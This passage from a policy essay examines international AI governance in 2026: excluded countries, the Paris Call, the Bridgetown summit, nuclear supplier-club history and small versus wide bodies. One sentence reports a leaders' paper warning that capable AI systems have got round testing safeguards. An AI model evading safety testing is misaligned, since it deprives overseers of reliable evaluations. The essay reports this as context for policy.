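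The result depends largely on which initiatives are counted. Only seven countries can sign a G7 statement, so the other 186 could not have joined that one. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and including any of these would have reduced the total from 118 to nearly zero. The 118 countries were therefore absent from a set of mostly selective initiatives, but not from all AI diplomacy. The count also doesn't distinguish countries that nobody invited from countries that never tried to join.

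In another respect, the count understates the problem, because a government that endorsed a finished summit declaration counts as a party just like one that spent two years drafting a convention. Twenty-one countries were party to only one initiative, and some of them probably had little influence even in that one.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the number of countries without a "meaningful voice" at over 100, which looks like the same figure rounded. A new count would probably be lower. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 summit in India, and only 75 had been party to any of the original seven initiatives, so at least a few of the 118 must have endorsed it, though that does not show that they helped to write it.

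### From New Delhi to Bridgetown

The India AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley and the first in a developing country. Both the United States and China endorsed its voluntary declaration. But Ahmad (2026) reports in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology chief, used the summit to reject multilateral governance in favour of bilateral deals. Endorsing a widely supported declaration evidently did not commit the United States, the leading AI power, to working through a broad international body.

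China made the opposite offer in July. At a conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping announced the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which is headquartered in the city, and described it as an answer "to the call of the Global South". India did not join, possibly because of security concerns and geopolitical alignments, according to The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). The article warns that India risks isolation, since many of its partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies did join. The organisation presents itself as a home for developing countries, but its 29 founders include only a minority of them, and it is centred on one of the two leading AI powers.

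A Western group formed in September through direct contact between leaders. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney about a plan to regulate AI. Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada was in. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms. Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, then published a two-page paper, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which is on the Finnish presidency's website. It warns that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards. By 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing of the most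 advanced models and possibly an international oversight body.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the six governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and following safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. A country without such an authority gains little from the last commitment.

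The signatories' versions of the text differ slightly. The French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits the word. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something much wider at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He called on member states to spend no more than a year developing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents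 and near misses. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

The deadline is realistic for some kinds of framework. The General Assembly needed only eleven months to create a panel and a dialogue based on the advisory body's report. But the missile control guidelines and the nuclear treaty took years to negotiate. A year may be enough to agree on how to report incidents, but probably not to create an inspectorate.

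The summit's participants also proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, and called for more investment in the Global South's ability to build and manage AI. The Bridgetown talks thus combined safety with access to technology, as the nuclear treaty had done in 1968. The Paris signatories also said they wanted AI to be "widely available to all", but their three main commitments were on safety and accountability.

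### Who cites the nuclear and missile clubs?

If the history of the supplier clubs lowers trust in AI governance, some officials or scholars from developing countries can be expected to say so when they judge AI proposals. Ahmad's essay in a Pakistani newspaper comes close. He begins with Atoms for Peace, the American programme announced in 1953 that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that accepted oversight. He then describes the Symington and Pressler amendments, American laws that cut aid to Pakistan because of its nuclear programme. He writes that Pakistan learned that expertise was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction", and he sees the same bargain in American offers of AI chips and models.

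This argument is direct evidence that at least one person judges a new offer by an old refusal. But it comes from a single journalist, and Pakistan is among the countries where such an argument is most likely, since it has quarrelled with the nuclear suppliers for half a century. Pakistan also had a secret weapons programme, so its experience is a poor guide to how Kenya or Malaysia would judge an AI body.

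The sanctions he recalls were American laws, not decisions of a supplier club, and he blames Washington rather than closed groups in general. If distrust attaches mainly to the United States, a small body without it might arouse less suspicion than a universal body that it dominated. The Non-Aligned Movement describes a different problem, because it objects to the closed format itself.

The closest governments have come to linking supplier clubs with AI governance is China's series of General Assembly resolutions on peaceful uses. China has linked the resolutions to AI, but the governments that voted for them were judging export controls, not the Paris Call or the Hiroshima process, so their votes are not evidence of what they think of a body that tests AI models.

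Others cite nuclear history as a model for governing AI. A candidate to succeed Guterres wants rules for AI like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Zeff and colleagues describe the Western leaders' plan as an echo of the early nuclear treaties. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, call the nuclear regime one of the most successful cases of governing a new technology. They praise the IAEA for combining technical skill with political independence, and give the example of 2003, when its head contradicted the United States over Iraq. These speakers are thinking of the treaties and the IAEA, and they hardly mention the supplier clubs, which a listener in Islamabad may think of first.

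Many more complaints concern the present. In September 2026 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York, and Hindustan Times reported his message under the headline *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Guterres argued there that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Brazilian Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) warns that AI could concentrate power in a few countries and companies.

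These concerns can be explained without the history of the clubs. A government with no advanced chips and no say over the rules has reason to complain even if no supplier refused it a reactor in the 1970s. Recent events can also create distrust on their own. Ahmad reports that the US Commerce Department briefly moved to bar foreign nationals from two advanced AI systems that universities and companies abroad already relied on, then restored access at the end of June 2026. A researcher who lost access could worry about depending on American models without knowing about the London Club.

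The two kinds of grievance can reinforce each other, since someone who remembers earlier refusals may see a new decision as part of a pattern rather than an isolated case. To separate them, researchers would need to interview negotiators, preferably asking what shapes their view of an AI proposal before mentioning the clubs, because asking about the clubs directly would lead them towards an answer. No survey or interview study of this kind seems to exist. For now, the claim that the clubs have lowered trust in AI governance is plausible but has little direct support.

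### The case for starting small

The writer Moisés Naím defined minilateralism as gathering the "smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a problem. *Minilateralism and effective multilateralism in the global nuclear order*, which quotes him, reviews the arguments for this approach. Larger groups are harder to organise, each member has less to gain, and any unwilling member can block the rest if the group works by consensus. Supporters of small groups can add that in a fast-moving field like AI, a slow agreement may be obsolete by the time it takes effect.

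The Paris Call shows that a small group can act quickly, as the declaration came seven weeks after Støre and Stubb's paper. But its signatories accepted no binding duties, which makes speed easier, and an earlier small body, the Global Partnership on AI, was not fast. France and Canada led the creation of the partnership, which opened in 2020 and had 29 members when Backovsky and Bryson wrote about it. At the first Trump administration's insistence, its terms of reference ruled out "developing high-level AI norms or policy". For three years its steering committee took this to mean that the partnership's experts should not study governance at all.

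Membership disputes also took up time. At a meeting in Tokyo in 2022, the partnership's members spent much of their time trying to persuade one member to accept another country's application, and failed. This criticism comes from Bryson, who was one of the partnership's experts and found the experience frustrating, but the dispute resembles those over admission to the nuclear and missile clubs.

Expertise is a better reason to start small. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon takes specialists, secure computers and cooperation from the developer, and few governments have all three. A meeting of 193 delegations is the wrong setting for designing such a test. But the people who design tests also gain power. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that because nobody can fully explain how advanced models work, authority passes to the institutions that certify and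 audit them. If a small network decides what counts as a safe model, everyone else has to trust its judgement, much as importers had to accept the suppliers' lists. Publishing the methods, as the Paris signatories promise to do, would let outsiders check the work but not decide what to test for.

Another argument for a small group is that only a few countries develop the most advanced models. Agreement among them would cover most of the immediate risk, just as agreement among seven suppliers covered most of the nuclear trade in 1975. This argument supports a group that includes the United States and China, but the existing small groups do not fit it well. Neither government signed the Paris Call, and no Chinese company did. Kissinger's officials, by contrast, included the Soviet Union in their plans from the start.

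The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly make up for the American absence, since these companies can change how they test models without waiting for the US government. But the government prefers its own arrangement with them. In September President Trump gathered executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

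### The case for starting wide

The advisory body argued that, as a matter of equity, people affected by a technology should have a meaningful role in decisions about it. Including governments also has practical benefits, because a government that helps write a rule can object before the text is final and later finds it harder to dismiss the rule as serving someone else's interest. The study of minilateralism cites research on a trade-off between efficiency and legitimacy, in which excluded states turn against what a small group has agreed.

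Small groups may lack the consent of those they affect, but universal bodies like the UN may also lack consent from the strongest states, which they most need to restrain. The United States objected to the UN panel's membership and has rejected multilateral control of AI. When a UN committee approved a text on AI governance in November 2026, the majority could adopt it but could not make the countries with the most advanced developers follow it.

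Supporters of bodies with wide membership also expect better compliance. Anyone can copy a published model, run it in another country and use it against a third, so rules that only a few governments apply will leave gaps. The advisory body predicted that, as AI spreads, it would become less and less believable that one state or group of states could control it. It wanted all countries to be able to share reports of incidents that overwhelm national agencies, because a fault discovered in one country may matter in others.

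Dozens of governments outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group copied its lists, so a small group can spread rules without first getting other countries' consent. But supervising the use of AI throughout an economy is harder than copying a list of controlled goods, because it requires money and willing officials. The training and shared computing power discussed in Bridgetown might improve compliance more than a seat at a meeting would.

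The last argument is that if Western governments write one set of rules and China's partners write another, companies will face conflicting demands and each side will distrust the other's tests. *State of AI Governance, 2025* (2026), from India's Takshashila Institution, already describes the rules as "fracturing along geopolitical fault lines". A Chinese-led organisation and a mostly Western declaration were created within four months of each other, which fits that description.

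Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* defends overlapping bodies, arguing that several centres of effort give "agility against setbacks or failures at any single point". If American opposition stalls the UN dialogue, for example, the safety institutes can keep improving their tests. Competition may also help poorer countries, since China's offer of training gives Western governments a reason to offer something too. These benefits depend on countries being free to deal with more than one centre, and on the centres recognising each other's work.

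The study of minilateralism finds that small groups complement wider institutions when they are willing to bring their work into those institutions and when others regard them as legitimate. The Paris signatories could do this by giving their test results to the UN panel and letting countries outside the group comment on the evaluation framework before it is final. Their declaration is still open for new endorsements, but endorsing it does not by itself let others change the text.

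### Governments with a foot in both

Some governments avoid choosing between the United States and China. Tran calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", meaning countries with enough technical skill and diplomatic freedom to work with both. They delay commitments, side with different powers on different issues, and translate between competing sets of rules.

India was one of the Global Partnership's most sought-after founding members and hosted the 2026 summit. It joined the American-led Pax Silica and stayed out of China's organisation, while continuing to speak for the Global South at the United Nations. Its interests also differ from those of the leaders who signed the September call. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) point out that India is not yet building the most advanced models, so spreading the use of AI and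 managing the consequences are more urgent for it than slowing development. The Hindustan Times opinion article *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* (2026) likewise treats AI governance as a contest over access.

Singapore has changed a small body, the Global Partnership on AI, from within. Backovsky and Bryson recall that early talk of the Partnership as a family of liberal democracies faded as Singapore took a leading role. Singapore is also a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes, and it worked with Rwanda at the UN on an AI guide for small states.

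Kenya was the only African country among the network's founders, and the only founder that was not rich. The network tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, which is widely spoken in Kenya, and Kenya's presence probably helped get it included. Developers had tested most models mainly in English, so testing in Kiswahili was a practical gain for millions of people.

But these countries have something to offer the groups that admit them, such as technical skill, a large market or regional influence. Most of the 118 have less to offer, and Kenya's seat does not give Chad or Malawi a vote. Gomes, the Brazilian adviser who wants an AI body with functions like the IAEA's, suggests creating regional authorities under organisations such as the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and the South American bloc Mercosur. They would check compliance, settle disputes and adapt standards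 to local law. Small countries could then share specialists and help check compliance, although they would still need a say in writing the rules.
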